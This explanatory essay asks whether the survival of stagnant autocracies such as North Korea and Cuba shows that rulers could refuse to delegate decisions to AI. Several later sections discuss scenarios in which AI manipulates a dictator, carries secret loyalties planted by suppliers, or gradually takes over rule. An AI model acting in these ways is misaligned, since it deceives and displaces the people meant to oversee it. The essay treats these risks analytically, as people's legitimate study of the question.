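# The survival of stagnant autocracies such as North Korea and Cuba, and whether it shows that rulers can refuse AI

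## Two regimes that fell behind and stayed in power

North Korea and Cuba are one-party states whose economies have fallen far behind those of countries that were once their equals. The North Korean regime has held power since 1948 and the Cuban one since 1959. Both relied on Soviet aid and went through a severe slump when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but neither regime fell. Their survival bears on whether a ruler can refuse to hand decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) when rival states hand theirs over and grow richer and stronger as a result.

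### Who rules, and how the economies work

Kim Il-sung ruled North Korea until his death in 1994. His son Kim Jong-il ruled until late 2011, and Kim Jong-il's son Kim Jong-un has ruled since then. No other communist regime has passed power down within a family twice, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report North Korea* (2026). The Korean Workers' Party chooses the single candidate on each ballot and controls the courts, and every association belongs to either the party or the state.

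Until the 1990s the North Korean state supplied households with food and necessities through a ration system. According to Koen and Beom's OECD working paper *North Korea* (2020), that system largely collapsed during the famine of that decade, and people turned to kitchen plots and informal markets. The regime later accepted the markets. Bertelsmann Stiftung counts about 450 official ones, where local authorities take part of the merchants' earnings even though North Korea formally abolished taxes in 1974. State firms trade for profit, and the leader rewards loyal officials with rents, meaning income that a ruler receives without taxing a productive population, such as oil revenue, aid, or payment for soldiers and workers sent abroad. The National Committee on North Korea's *North Korea's Shackled Economy* estimates that Pyongyang still dictates perhaps half of all transactions, far more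 than any other central government.

In Cuba, Fidel Castro took power in 1959 at the head of a guerrilla army. His brother Raúl succeeded him, then handed Miguel Díaz-Canel the presidency in 2018 and the leadership of the Communist Party, the only legal party, in 2021. The state owns the large enterprises and tolerates a small private sector. *What Went Wrong* (Devereux, 2021), a long-run study of Cuban living standards, traces the revolution's economic history from a chaotic first decade through orthodox central planning in the 1970s to three decades of half-hearted reforms, many later reversed. For much of that time Cuba had a patron, meaning a foreign state that supplies a regime with money, fuel, food, arms or protection. Its patron was first the Soviet Union and later Venezuela.

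### The gap between the two Koreas

In 1965, after a short visit to North Korea, the economist Joan Robinson wrote that its achievements put every other postwar economic miracle "in the shade". Koen and Beom open their paper with the passage as an example of what gullible visitors believed. But the North did start ahead of the South. Duol Kim (2021) estimates that its output per person was 30 to 50 percent higher before the 1960s, because it had industrialised in the 1930s.

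Economists disagree about when South Korea caught up with the North. *Differences in Estimates of North Korea's GNP* (Jeon 1982), a survey for the RAND Corporation, compares two sets of estimates. The CIA put the North about 16 percent ahead in 1970, at 425 dollars a head against 365. The Korea Development Institute (KDI), a South Korean government think tank, put the South ahead by about the same margin, at 242 dollars against 208. The CIA dated the South's overtaking to 1976 and KDI to 1969. Kim Byung-Yeon, an economist at Seoul National University, prefers 1968. In *North Korea's GDP*, a KDI interview, he calls the belief in an affluent North up to the mid-1970s a myth, and he distrusts the United Nations' date of 1974 because the UN mostly relies on what member states report. Rough parity around 1970 is about as precise as the evidence allows.

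After that the two economies diverged. Kim estimates that North Korean output per person grew by only 1.9 percent a year from 1954 to 1989, with growth slowing sharply from the early 1960s. According to figures that Koen and Beom report, the economy shrank by around 30 percent between 1990 and 1998, as Soviet support ended and China began to charge market prices for its exports. At least several hundred thousand people died of hunger or related illness.

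South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, publishes the most widely used estimates of the North's economy. It estimates that income per person in 2025 was 1.87 million won in the North and 52.57 million won in the South, according to its latest figures, reported in July in The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). The North's figure was 3.6 percent of the South's. After three years of growth above 3 percent, helped by trade with Russia, that is only slightly more than the 3.4 percent for 2022 in the Bank of Korea's *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2022* (2023).

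| Year | Estimate | North, per person | South, per person | South as a multiple of North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | CIA, in Jeon | $425 | $365 | 0.9 |
| 1970 | Korea Development Institute, in Jeon | $208 | $242 | 1.2 |
| 1974 | United Nations, in KDI | $518 | $575 | 1.1 |
| 2022 | Bank of Korea | 1.43m won | 42.49m won | 29.7 |
| 2025 | Bank of Korea, in The Korea Times | 1.87m won | 52.57m won | 28.1 |

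The last column shows a version of the productivity gap, the ratio of output per person in leading economies to that in a lagging one. The Korean figures measure income, which differs from output only by a country's net earnings from abroad.

### How such estimates are made

North Korea itself provides almost no usable economic data. It published regular but patchy statistics until 1960 and then stopped. Lee Suk, who directed KDI's research on the northern economy, calls the years from the early 1960s to the end of the 1980s a "statistical blackout" in KDI's *North Korean Statistics and Research on the North Korean Economy* (2021). Researchers have had to estimate income from proxies such as cement output, calorie intake or brightness at night. They measure how a proxy relates to income in countries with good data, then apply that relationship to North Korea.

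The Bank of Korea uses a different method. Every year since 1991, it has gathered estimates of physical quantities, such as how much coal or steel the North produced. The Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016* lists intelligence, foreign trade agencies and South Korea's Ministry of Unification among the suppliers of its data. The Bank values these quantities at South Korean prices, then applies South Korean value-added ratios, the share of a product's price left after the producer pays for materials and other inputs. It therefore counts a tonne of North Korean steel as if a South Korean mill had made it and sold it in the South. The Bank warns readers not to compare the results directly with figures for other countries.

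Critics think the result makes the North's economy look better than it is. 38 North's *Why and How Estimates of North Korean GDP* (2024) objects that southern prices hide northern inflation and that the method ignores unpaid labour, such as that of schoolchildren and students sent by the state to transplant rice. The labour objection bears more on what households receive than on what the country produces, since rice planted by unpaid students is still output. The Bank estimates that output fell by 8.4 percent between 2017 and 2022. Kim Byung-Yeon, working from defectors' accounts of household income, puts the fall at 25 percent, though defectors are not a representative sample and their memories can fail. Satellite images of night lights, however, suggest faster growth since the mid-2000s than the Bank reports, according to Asia Business Daily's *Analyzing North Korea's Economy Using Satellite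 Nighttime Light and Maritime Traffic Data*.

If Kim is right about 2017 to 2022 and the Bank's starting level was sound, the ratio for 2022 rises from about 30 to about 36. Jeon found that estimates for the 1970s differed by a factor of two. An error that large today would put the true ratio anywhere between 14 and 56. Around 1970, the uncertainty was too large to tell which Korea was richer, but even a ratio of 14 would make the South far richer today.

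### Cuba and its former equals

Cuba was a middle-income country before the revolution. Ward and Devereux (2012), in *The Road Not Taken*, estimate its income per person at about 30 percent of the US level, among the highest in Latin America. Devereux compares consumption per person in 1955, including government-provided schooling and health care, in 2017 dollars adjusted for price differences. Cuba's figure was $3,734, level with Argentina's, a little below Uruguay's ($4,374) and above Chile's ($2,987). Panama and Costa Rica had about half as much, at $1,920 each.

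That made Cuba 17th in the world. By 2017 it ranked 90th of 140 countries, at about the level of Bolivia or Guatemala. Cuba had already dropped to 46th by 1980, while it still had generous Soviet aid, but Argentina fell almost as far over the same years, from 16th to 41st. After the aid ended, Cuba dropped further, to 79th by 1996. Devereux (2020) estimates in *The Absolution of History* that Cuban output per person grew by 40 percent from 1957 to 2017, or 0.6 percent a year. Central planning alone does not explain so poor a result, since output per person in communist Eastern Europe doubled between 1960 and 1990 while Cuba's rose by a quarter.

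Free-market and socialist writers agree that Cuba fell behind the Dominican Republic, but they disagree about why. *The Moral of Cuba's Economic Story*, from the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, notes that Cuba was the richer country in 1959 and now has less than half the Dominican Republic's income per person. It blames communism. Jacobin's *US Empire Has Strangled Cuba* (2026), from the socialist left, makes the same comparison but blames the US embargo, in force since 1962. Devereux thinks the embargo mattered, at least early on, but that Soviet aid made up for it. This dispute is secondary to the question of survival, because the government stayed in power whatever caused the decline.

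The Cuban figures are also unreliable. A paper from the Association for the Study of the Cuban Economy (ASCE) argues that changes in official statistics make comparisons with 1958 meaningless. The Dominican comparison relies on the database of the economic historian Angus Maddison. He lacked price data for Cuba in 1990 and assumed an income 15 percent below the Latin American average, according to a note reproduced in Nintil's *The paradox of Cuban GDP*. Cuba certainly fell behind, but "less than half" is a rough estimate. Cuba also did well on measures that income leaves out, ranking 32nd of the same 140 countries for life expectancy and schooling in 2017, though Devereux cautions that pressure on doctors to report low infant mortality has probably inflated the life expectancy figures.

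### Income, equipment and technology

"Falling behind" covers several conditions that do not always go together. Low income is the one that the figures above measure.

Old equipment is another reason they fell behind. Pyo, Cho and Kim found in *Estimating Capital Stock in North Korea and Its Implications* that North Korea's stock of buildings and machines was only 24 percent larger in 2018 than in 1989, growth of less than 1 percent a year. Koen and Beom describe its industry as dilapidated and short of investment, maintenance and spare parts. They link this to military spending, which was, by one estimate, about 23 percent of output between 2010 and 2016. Cuba has also invested extraordinarily little since 1989.

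A country's distance from the technological frontier is the gap between the methods it can use and the best in use anywhere, and it varies widely by field. North Korea builds nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles, yet in 2022 only 54.7 percent of its people had electricity. A poor regime can therefore come close to the frontier in the few fields where its ruler chooses to spend. The same could be true of AI. A poor government could buy or copy a few advanced systems for its police or missile forces, and a government that could afford them might still decide against it.

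### Forecasts of collapse

Many informed people expected the North Korean regime to fall, and *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (Byman and Lind, 2010) collects their predictions. In 1994 some Clinton administration officials reportedly agreed to support providing North Korea with nuclear power reactors because they assumed the regime would be gone before Washington had to deliver them. In 1997 General Gary Luck, who commanded US forces in Korea, declared that the country would "disintegrate", and a team of US government and outside experts predicted collapse within five years. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, warned in 2000 that sudden and radical change "could come at any time". In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, described North Korea as "teetering on the edge of economic collapse".

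The experts of 1997 set a deadline, which passed in 2002 with Kim Jong-il still in office. Tenet spoke only of a possibility, which no outcome could refute, and Wolfowitz was talking about the economy. All of them assumed that hardship on this scale must sooner or later endanger the government. Byman and Lind rejected that assumption in 2010, arguing that the usual tools of dictatorship all still worked and that a revolution or coup remained unlikely, though they declined to say that the regime would last indefinitely. The regime has since survived another succession and tighter sanctions.

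### AI delegation and selection pressure

AI delegation means handing economic, administrative, military or policing decisions to AI systems, rather than using them as tools under close human direction. A ministry has delegated if it lets a system set grain quotas and send out the trucks with nobody reviewing the orders, whereas an official who asks a chatbot to help draft a grain plan is using a tool. Selection pressure is the tendency of competition to remove or reshape states that perform worse than their rivals. It can work through conquest, coup or revolution, and also through fear of them, when a ruler copies a rival's methods to avoid the fate of that rival's victims.

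Some writers on AI expect selection pressure to push governments into delegating to it. The thesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, relies heavily on this pressure. The argument is that states that keep people in charge will fall behind those that don't, rulers whose states fall behind will lose power, and rulers who see this coming will delegate. North Korea and Cuba are evidence against the second step, because their rulers kept power through two of the worst relative declines of the past century. If falling behind does not remove rulers, it may not force them to delegate either. How far this applies to AI depends partly on whether an AI-driven gap would stay within the range of past ones. The Korean ratio of about 28 to 1 is a rough measure of the gap a regime has already survived.

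## Three answers to whether rulers can refuse AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument from selection pressure at length. It says that among decision-makers under pressure to rely less on people, "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

There are three main answers to whether autocrats could refuse AI. The first is that they could, for the same reasons that the North Korean and Cuban regimes have stayed in power. The second is that refusing AI would leave a regime behind its rivals in a way that no regime has yet survived. The third is that rivals hardly matter, because autocrats would hand decisions to AI to control their own officials, soldiers and citizens.

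### Rulers can refuse

No writer on AI appears to have drawn this conclusion from North Korea or Cuba. The case below combines the record of the two regimes with points that several writers have made separately.

1. Competition between states rarely removes a state or a ruler for poor performance.
2. An autocrat needs the support of a small ruling circle of officers, officials and relatives, and these people bear little of the cost of backwardness.
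3. The ruler and the circle care more about staying in power than about growth.
4. Refusing AI delegation would leave the country poorer and weaker than its rivals, but it would threaten the regime only in ways that earlier backwardness already did.
5. North Korea and Cuba have withstood those threats for decades.

Therefore an autocrat in a similar position can refuse AI delegation indefinitely.

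The doubt about competition goes back at least to an online exchange in 2019. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that the cost of coordinating employees limits how large an organisation can grow, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most human intellectual work, would largely remove that limit. A country could then run its economy through a single AGI, perhaps under one supreme leader, and outcompete any country unwilling to do so. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked in the comments what makes less efficient countries disappear, since no rule closes a country the way insolvency closes a firm. He granted that direct military competition would pressure states, and suggested that without it, voters in a badly run country might still replace the government. Voters in North Korea and Cuba cannot do this, because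 they cannot choose another party.

The Diplomat (2025) describes Kim Jong-un as ruling through a small coalition whose members receive sources of revenue and other perks in return for loyalty, while the regime extracts labour from the rest of the population and represses it. If that is right, a fall in national output troubles the coalition's members only when it cuts into their own revenue. They may want more than an income, though. According to Persuasion's *Why North Korea Survives*, the regime's messages to its elites promise economic prosperity and modernisation, and one sign in Pyongyang called for a "high-tech breakthrough". Such promises suggest that the elites care about modernisation. Ordinary backwardness probably does them little harm, but they might resent a technological gap that put far better medical treatment out of their reach.

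Research on oil states supports the claim that rulers rank survival above growth. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on how AI will affect governments' incentives, quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that ruling elites try first to stay in power and enrich themselves only as far as that allows. In the formal model in *Technology adoption in autocratic economies*, rulers who can tax natural resources gain less from technology that would widen the rest of the tax base, so they block more of it.

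In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, questions how hard leaders would have to compete, and asks how that pressure compares with their selfish reasons for keeping control. He points out that a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, and a small number of companies dominate AI, and that dozens of people run them. If their AI is aligned with them, meaning that it does what they want, these people could ask truthful AI advisers, far more capable than any human, whether competing was leading them to lose power.

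They would also deal with one another repeatedly. In game theory, two players who would each gain by cheating in a single round can keep cooperating if they expect many more rounds, so Davidson thinks leaders could agree to limit the competition. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

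This helps the case for refusal less than it might seem to. A ruler in Pyongyang or Havana would probably not be included in talks between Washington and Beijing, and could not count on their restraint. Davidson also does not expect leaders to refuse AI. He expects people to end up making almost none of the decisions, and he thinks that withholding control from well-aligned AI could be "a grave mistake". He denies that leaders would lose their power by delegating, so an autocrat who agreed with all of his notes could still delegate.

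In the discussion under Davidson's notes, Jan Kulveit answered that the people at the top control less than Davidson supposes, and that the person nominally in charge of a state is often closer to its servant. Thirteenth-century English kings had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds. Today His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects the money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government uses it. Another commenter objected that kings first lost their powers by force rather than gradual drift. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and James II was deposed, and only then did British kings give up the rest of their powers peacefully. If the objection is right, a ruler with loyal troops loses power only to someone prepared to fight for it, or in fear of such a fight, which supports the view that rulers can refuse AI.

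Another of the paper's authors suggested that leaders might give up control knowingly. A ruler could agree to let an AI take over the domain after a hundred years of wealth and power. Each ruler who accepted would gain strength in the short term, pushing others to accept too. Delegation could therefore spread even if nobody threatened to remove rulers who refused. A ruler who means to leave the country to a child might still turn the bargain down.

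The weakest part of the case is the assumption that an AI-driven gap would threaten a regime only in familiar ways. The history of North Korea and Cuba cannot support that assumption, because both regimes fell behind when every state still depended on human labour.

### An AI-driven gap would be different

Kulveit and colleagues build their account of the state on that dependence. Governments have needed people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the offices. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that this need made governments more responsive. A state that had to compete needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, so it paid for schools and extended political rights. They name South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies where such investment helped to bring about democracy after two generations. AI would loosen the dependence by providing revenue, policing, military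 force and legal work that now come from citizens. Their account supplies most of a case that the survival of past laggards is a poor guide:

1. Until now every state has relied on people for defence, production and regulation, so a lagging regime had the same basic resource as its rivals.
2. AI can replace people in nearly all of this work, and a government can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train.
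3. States that go on relying on people will therefore fall behind states that give more power to AI, and by a wider margin than laggards fell behind before.
4. A margin that wide would let the leading states overthrow a holdout, cut off its support or frighten it into copying them.

Therefore rulers who refuse AI delegation will either lose power or change their minds.

The paper argues for the claims about dependence and replacement in detail, but its section on states is more cautious than its summary about what happens to holdouts. The section says that countries relying on people "might find themselves at a significant disadvantage in international relations". North Korea and Cuba have survived at a significant disadvantage for decades. Whether such a disadvantage would lead to displacement depends on how large the gap would be and what the leading states would do with it, and the section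 gives no figures for either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is similarly guarded, saying that new competitive pressures "may" encourage societies to hand functions over to AI gradually, at the expense of important values.

There is still good reason to think that AI would hurt a lagging regime in new ways. Poor countries with large armies have been able to use manpower to make up for some of the equipment they lacked, but this would be much harder against AI. Drago and Laine compare the arrival of advanced AI to the sudden appearance of a foreign nation with more inhabitants than any existing country, all of them cheaper, smarter and faster than human workers.

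Both regimes have also earned money by sending soldiers or workers abroad, and a patron that could use machines for the same jobs would have less reason to pay for people. A ruler could keep AI out of every ministry and still lose income because other governments had adopted it.

Some people who expect AI-run states to dominate think holdouts could survive. Dai conceded to Shah that, without a war, less efficient countries would not disappear. They would fall further behind in resources and bargaining power until their views hardly affected the long-run future, and Dai thought forecasters might as well ignore them.

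On this view, a regime can survive and the thesis of gradual disempowerment can still be true. North Korea and Cuba together hold less than 0.5% of the world's population. If both stayed under human rule while AI systems ran the economies, armies and governments of all other countries, nearly everyone would still have lost their influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder condition in their discussion of culture. Many Indigenous peoples of North America produce more elaborate art than ever with modern tools, yet their cultures are marginal within the states around them. A holdout could similarly keep its sovereignty but have no influence on the rest of the world. Most of its people might have no more say than North Koreans have now, in which case "human control" would mean control by a few.

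The survival of stagnant regimes therefore counts against the claim that every ruler must delegate to AI or fall, but not against the claim that humanity as a whole could lose its influence.

This defence has a weakness, which Shah pointed out. Competition shapes firms and species because the losers disappear. If states that refuse AI survive, this kind of selection cannot spread delegation among governments. Governments would instead have to foresee the long-run stakes and care enough to act on them. Dai replied that more immediate pressures would be enough, including war, domestic politics, and the desire of leaders and voters for power and prestige. He recalled that when Soviet planning seemed likely to outperform markets, many people in the West favoured adopting it. The example shows that fear of falling behind can change opinion without conquest. But the Western market economies never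 adopted central planning, and the forecast was wrong. Dai himself called the episode a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future.

### Rulers would adopt AI for control

An autocrat might want AI even in a world without rivals, because of the people on whom the regime depends.

1. Autocrats have more to fear from their own subordinates than from popular revolutions.
2. They cannot do without subordinates. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders or join a coup.
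3. AI systems under the ruler's control form no power base of their own, take no bribes and do not disobey out of conviction.
4. Autocrats put staying in power first.

Therefore autocrats will replace subordinates with AI once it can do the work, whatever other states do.

The last premise also appears in the case for refusal, where it leads to the opposite conclusion. A ruler who cares little about growth has little reason to let AI plan the economy, but a strong reason to let it monitor the generals.

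The points about security forces and loyal machines come from Kulveit and colleagues, who describe two ways soldiers and police restrain a government. They can overthrow it, or stand aside while others do, if it antagonises them too much or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from. They can also refuse particular orders, as units or as individuals. Automation would weaken both restraints. *The Alignment Trap* argues that Stalin's fear of rivals was rational because no dictator can be sure that human subordinates are loyal. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that new rulers could replace even the loyal supporters of their coup with AI, and that their hold on power would then be more stable than any before.

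In SpotMedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says that the Securitate, communist Romania's secret police, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers and still could not follow everyone all the time. A future dictator could collect the information through phones, cameras and drones and have AI analyse it. Harari says that Iran already enforces its headscarf law this way. Cameras recognise an unveiled woman in her own car, and the system punishes her at once, for instance by confiscating the car. If no official reviews the penalty, Iran has delegated a policing decision to AI.

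Poor autocracies have bought advanced technology for similar purposes before. Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* reports research by Professors Jacob Hariri and Asger Wingender on the spread of weapons. In 2010 the poorest countries had lower incomes per person than the richest countries had in 1820, yet on average they had adopted as many military technologies as the rich group had in the 1960s. Autocrats rule many of these countries, and the weapons help them resist pro-democracy movements. The precedent is limited because rifles and tanks need soldiers and so leave the ruler as dependent on the army as before, whereas AI appeals to rulers because it might end that dependence.

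Replacing officers and officials with AI would be dangerous for the ruler during the transition, because the ruler still needs their support. Their bargaining power depends on being hard to replace, and some of them would notice that they were losing it. A ruler who moved too quickly could provoke the coup that AI was meant to prevent.

For ordinary citizens, the outcome could resemble life in a rentier state, one that lives mainly on rents. Drago and Laine call the AI version the intelligence curse, in which governments and companies lose their incentive to invest in people once AI does the work. They expect it to be stronger than the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Oil can run out, while AI keeps improving. An oil state also still needs people to extract the oil and to run the government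 and army, jobs that AI could take over.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. They expect other states' budgets to look more like Saudi Arabia's as AI companies replace workers as the source of tax.

Rentier states vary too much for the comparison to settle how a ruler would behave. Eibl and Hertog, quoted by Drago and Laine, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource incomes of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. A single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper that makes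 the same comparison with AI, lists Oman among rentier states and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's figures. Drago and Laine's own list of rentier states includes Norway, a rich democracy.

Kulveit and colleagues draw the narrower lesson that a state becomes more independent of its citizens when it needs them less. This helps explain how a regime can neglect its people and survive. But it gives a ruler who already lives on rents no new reason to adopt AI, and a poor country without an AI industry would have few AI profits to tax.

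Harari agrees that autocrats should fear their subordinates above all, and thinks they should fear AI for the same reason. In *Nexus* (2024) he treats political systems as information networks. A dictatorship sends all its information to one centre, and Soviet officials could not process it fast enough to make good economic decisions. Harari accepts that AI could help dictators by removing that handicap, but he doubts that it would make them safe. He says in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, while subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. A dictator who relies on AI would be taking on a subordinate more powerful than any of these. Harari's advice to such rulers is "Don't rush to embrace AI."

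Harari thinks that AI could capture a dictatorship far more easily than a democracy. An AI that learned to manipulate a US president might still meet opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. In a dictatorship, he told SpotMedia, it would have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". SuperSummary's study guide to his book *Nexus* quotes him as saying that dictators are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) adds that authoritarian states rely heavily on coercion, but even their harshest methods cannot frighten an AI agent into confessing or obeying.

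A ruler could also lose control without any manipulation. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) uses the example of Ming China, where others drafted decisions and the emperor approved them. When AI does the drafting, it is easiest for an official to approve the draft, because an official who overrides the system and makes a mistake takes the full blame, while one who follows it can point to its reliability. The ruler keeps the right to refuse but gradually loses the practical ability to do so. In a country where officials can be jailed or killed for a mistake, the incentive to approve would be even stronger.

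These arguments disagree mainly because they assume different things about alignment. The claim that AI forms no independent power base holds only if the ruler controls the AI, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. Harari assumes that the ruler has "no chance of controlling" it. *The Chancellor Trap* depends on neither assumption, because even an AI that drafts faithfully can leave the ruler unable to judge its drafts.

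The AI could also be aligned with somebody else. Forethought warns that such secret loyalties would be hard to detect. The danger is greatest for a lagging regime, which would probably have to buy, copy or steal systems trained by foreigners. It could not easily rule out that the supplier, or one of its own engineers, had given them a secret loyalty.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a small elite that controls what AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. In the model, even if the AI is unaligned, the elite stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent. That might protect an elite that controls chip factories and data centres, but neither Kim Jong-un nor the Cuban leadership controls the world's supply of these.

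In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit asked whom a government's AI would be aligned with, a question that matters more for autocracies than he noted. If it served the US government as an institution, he expected officials to end up signing off its decisions. If it served the president personally, the republic would become a personal dictatorship, and he expected both the state and its citizens to resist. In an existing personal dictatorship, far fewer people could object. Such a ruler is better placed than any president to benefit if engineers can make AI reliably loyal to one person, but is in more danger than a president if they cannot, because no court or legislature would check an AI that had gained control of the ruler.

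### Where the answers part

Part of the disagreement disappears once "can" and "will" are separate. A ruler may be able to refuse AI and still not want to. Refusal also need not cover everything. A regime could let AI run its police while keeping it out of economic planning, in which case the argument from control would be right about the police and the argument for refusal right about the economy. The rest depends on matters of fact:

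- How often regimes that fell far behind have lost power, and whether backwardness was the cause. If most of them fell for that reason, North Korea and Cuba are exceptions and the case for refusal loses its first premise.
- What kept the two regimes going, and whether it would last in a world run by AI. Repression may not depend on what other countries do, but money from a patron does.
- How far and how fast an AI-driven gap would grow beyond the 28 to 1 between the two Koreas.
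- Whether the leading powers would use their advantage against a holdout. Shah and Dai disagreed about economic competition but agreed that military competition would put pressure on states.
- Whether AI makes a ruler harder or easier to remove. Rulers who expect to control it have reason to adopt it at home even if no rival does, and rulers who share Harari's fear have reason to keep it out even at a high price.

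## How often stagnant autocracies survive

Concluding from North Korea and Cuba that stagnant autocracies are hard to remove risks survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that happened to last. East Germany and Albania were also communist states that fell far behind the countries to their west, and both regimes are gone.

Suppose 100 stagnant autocracies start in the same year, and every year 5 percent of those still in power fall. About 13 would remain after 40 years (0.95^40 ≈ 0.13). About three would remain after 67 years, the Cuban regime's present age, and about two after 78 years, North Korea's. Someone who studied only the two survivors could find plenty of reasons why such regimes last, even though the other 98 fell.

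A few regimes can therefore last a very long time even if the risk of falling is high. Estimating that risk requires counting the regimes that fell as well as those that survived.

### Rulers, regimes and states

In *New Data Set* (2014), Geddes, Wright and Frantz identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. They define a regime by the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who can influence them. By this definition, North Korea has had one regime under three rulers, while Iran, an autocracy since 1925, has had two regimes because clerics took over from the shah's court in 1979.

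The median autocratic regime lasted 14 years, while rulers lasted about seven years on average before being removed. About 13 percent of military regimes fell each year, compared with about 2 percent of monarchies. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy.

*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) used similar data going back to 1900. It recorded 300 breakdowns in 5,723 country-years, or 5.2 percent a year, where a country-year is one country observed for one year. The 5 percent in the example above is therefore realistic for autocracies in general, but neither dataset has a separate category for stagnant ones.

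Other definitions of a regime's end give different survival estimates. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) counts smaller changes of rules as the end of a regime. In the shah's Iran, it treats the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953 as breakdowns. Including democracies, it lists 925 regimes where Geddes and colleagues list 487, so a typical regime in its data lasts about half as long. *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves* (Houle, Kayser and Xiang, 2014) comes closer to measuring the survival of rulers, because it records a breakdown when a ruler loses office irregularly, for instance in a coup, or when the country becomes a democracy.

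| Study | What has to last | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Geddes and colleagues | The group that supplies leaders, and its rules | 280 autocratic regimes, 1946–2010 |
| Lachapelle and colleagues | The same | 355 autocratic regimes since 1900 |
| Djuve and colleagues | The rules for choosing and keeping leaders, read more strictly | Over 1,900 regimes, democracies included, 1789–2016 |
| Houle and colleagues | Mainly the ruler | 125 autocracies, 1875–2004 |

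None of these definitions requires a regime to keep its policies. China counts as a single regime since 1949, even though the Communist Party replaced central planning with markets. This matters for the question about AI because a ruler who survives by adopting what rivals use has not refused it.

The communist states are the closest thing to a test. Geddes and colleagues count 16 of them in 1988. Within a few years, five had ceased to exist as states, one had collapsed into warlordism and five had become democracies. The old regime survived in the other five. *Saving Socialism* (2026), a study of how Pyongyang interpreted the Soviet collapse, lists the five communist countries left after it as China, Cuba, North Korea, Laos and Vietnam. China, Laos and Vietnam had all turned to markets. Only two of the 16, North Korea and Cuba, kept both the ruling party and most of the old economic system.

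### Recessions and low income

An autocrat has to pay supporters and soldiers, and a slump leaves less money for both. Houle and colleagues concluded that economic crises trigger the breakdown of autocracies. They used data from about 5,500 country-years and measured each country's average growth over the previous three years. Because political trouble can also cause a slump, they ran a further test with rainfall, which affects farm economies but does not depend on politics. Whether a democracy or a new dictatorship follows a breakdown depends partly on how many neighbouring countries are democracies.

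Gasiorowski (1995) had found that recessions had no effect on transitions to democracy in the 97 largest Third World countries. The two results are compatible, because a study that counts only new democracies misses every dictatorship that falls to another dictatorship. Geddes and colleagues raise this objection to a similar finding by Adam Przeworski and his coauthors.

A slump appears to raise a regime's risk of falling only modestly. Lachapelle and colleagues compared regimes that fell with others that had reached the same age. In their main estimates, growth ten percentage points lower is associated with a yearly risk of falling about 23 percent higher, which would raise a 5.2 percent risk to 6.4 percent. On the same estimate, North Korea's contraction of roughly 4 percent a year between 1990 and 1998 would have raised its yearly risk by only about a tenth compared with an economy that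 was standing still. The regime's survival through the famine is therefore less surprising than the forecasters of the 1990s supposed.

Low income matters even less in these estimates. Halving a country's income raises the risk by about 2 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers dropped cases with missing data instead of filling the gaps, the increase was as high as 22 percent in some versions of the model, and the effect of growth became less certain. Djuve and colleagues, whose data include democracies, find more robust evidence that regimes fall more often in poor and slow-growing countries. They link low income especially to popular uprisings, the kind of threat that a strong police state is best equipped to stop.

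These studies all measure a country's own income and growth, not how far it has fallen behind others. A country that grows by 2 percent a year while its rivals grow by 6 percent falls steadily behind without a recession. North Korea did roughly this from the 1950s to the 1980s. The statistics are therefore better evidence about slumps than about the slow relative decline that refusing AI might cause.

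Outside income also affects how well autocracies withstand a slump. The political scientist Krishnarajan finds that revenue from natural resources protects them from breakdown during economic crises.

### Why revolutionary regimes last longer

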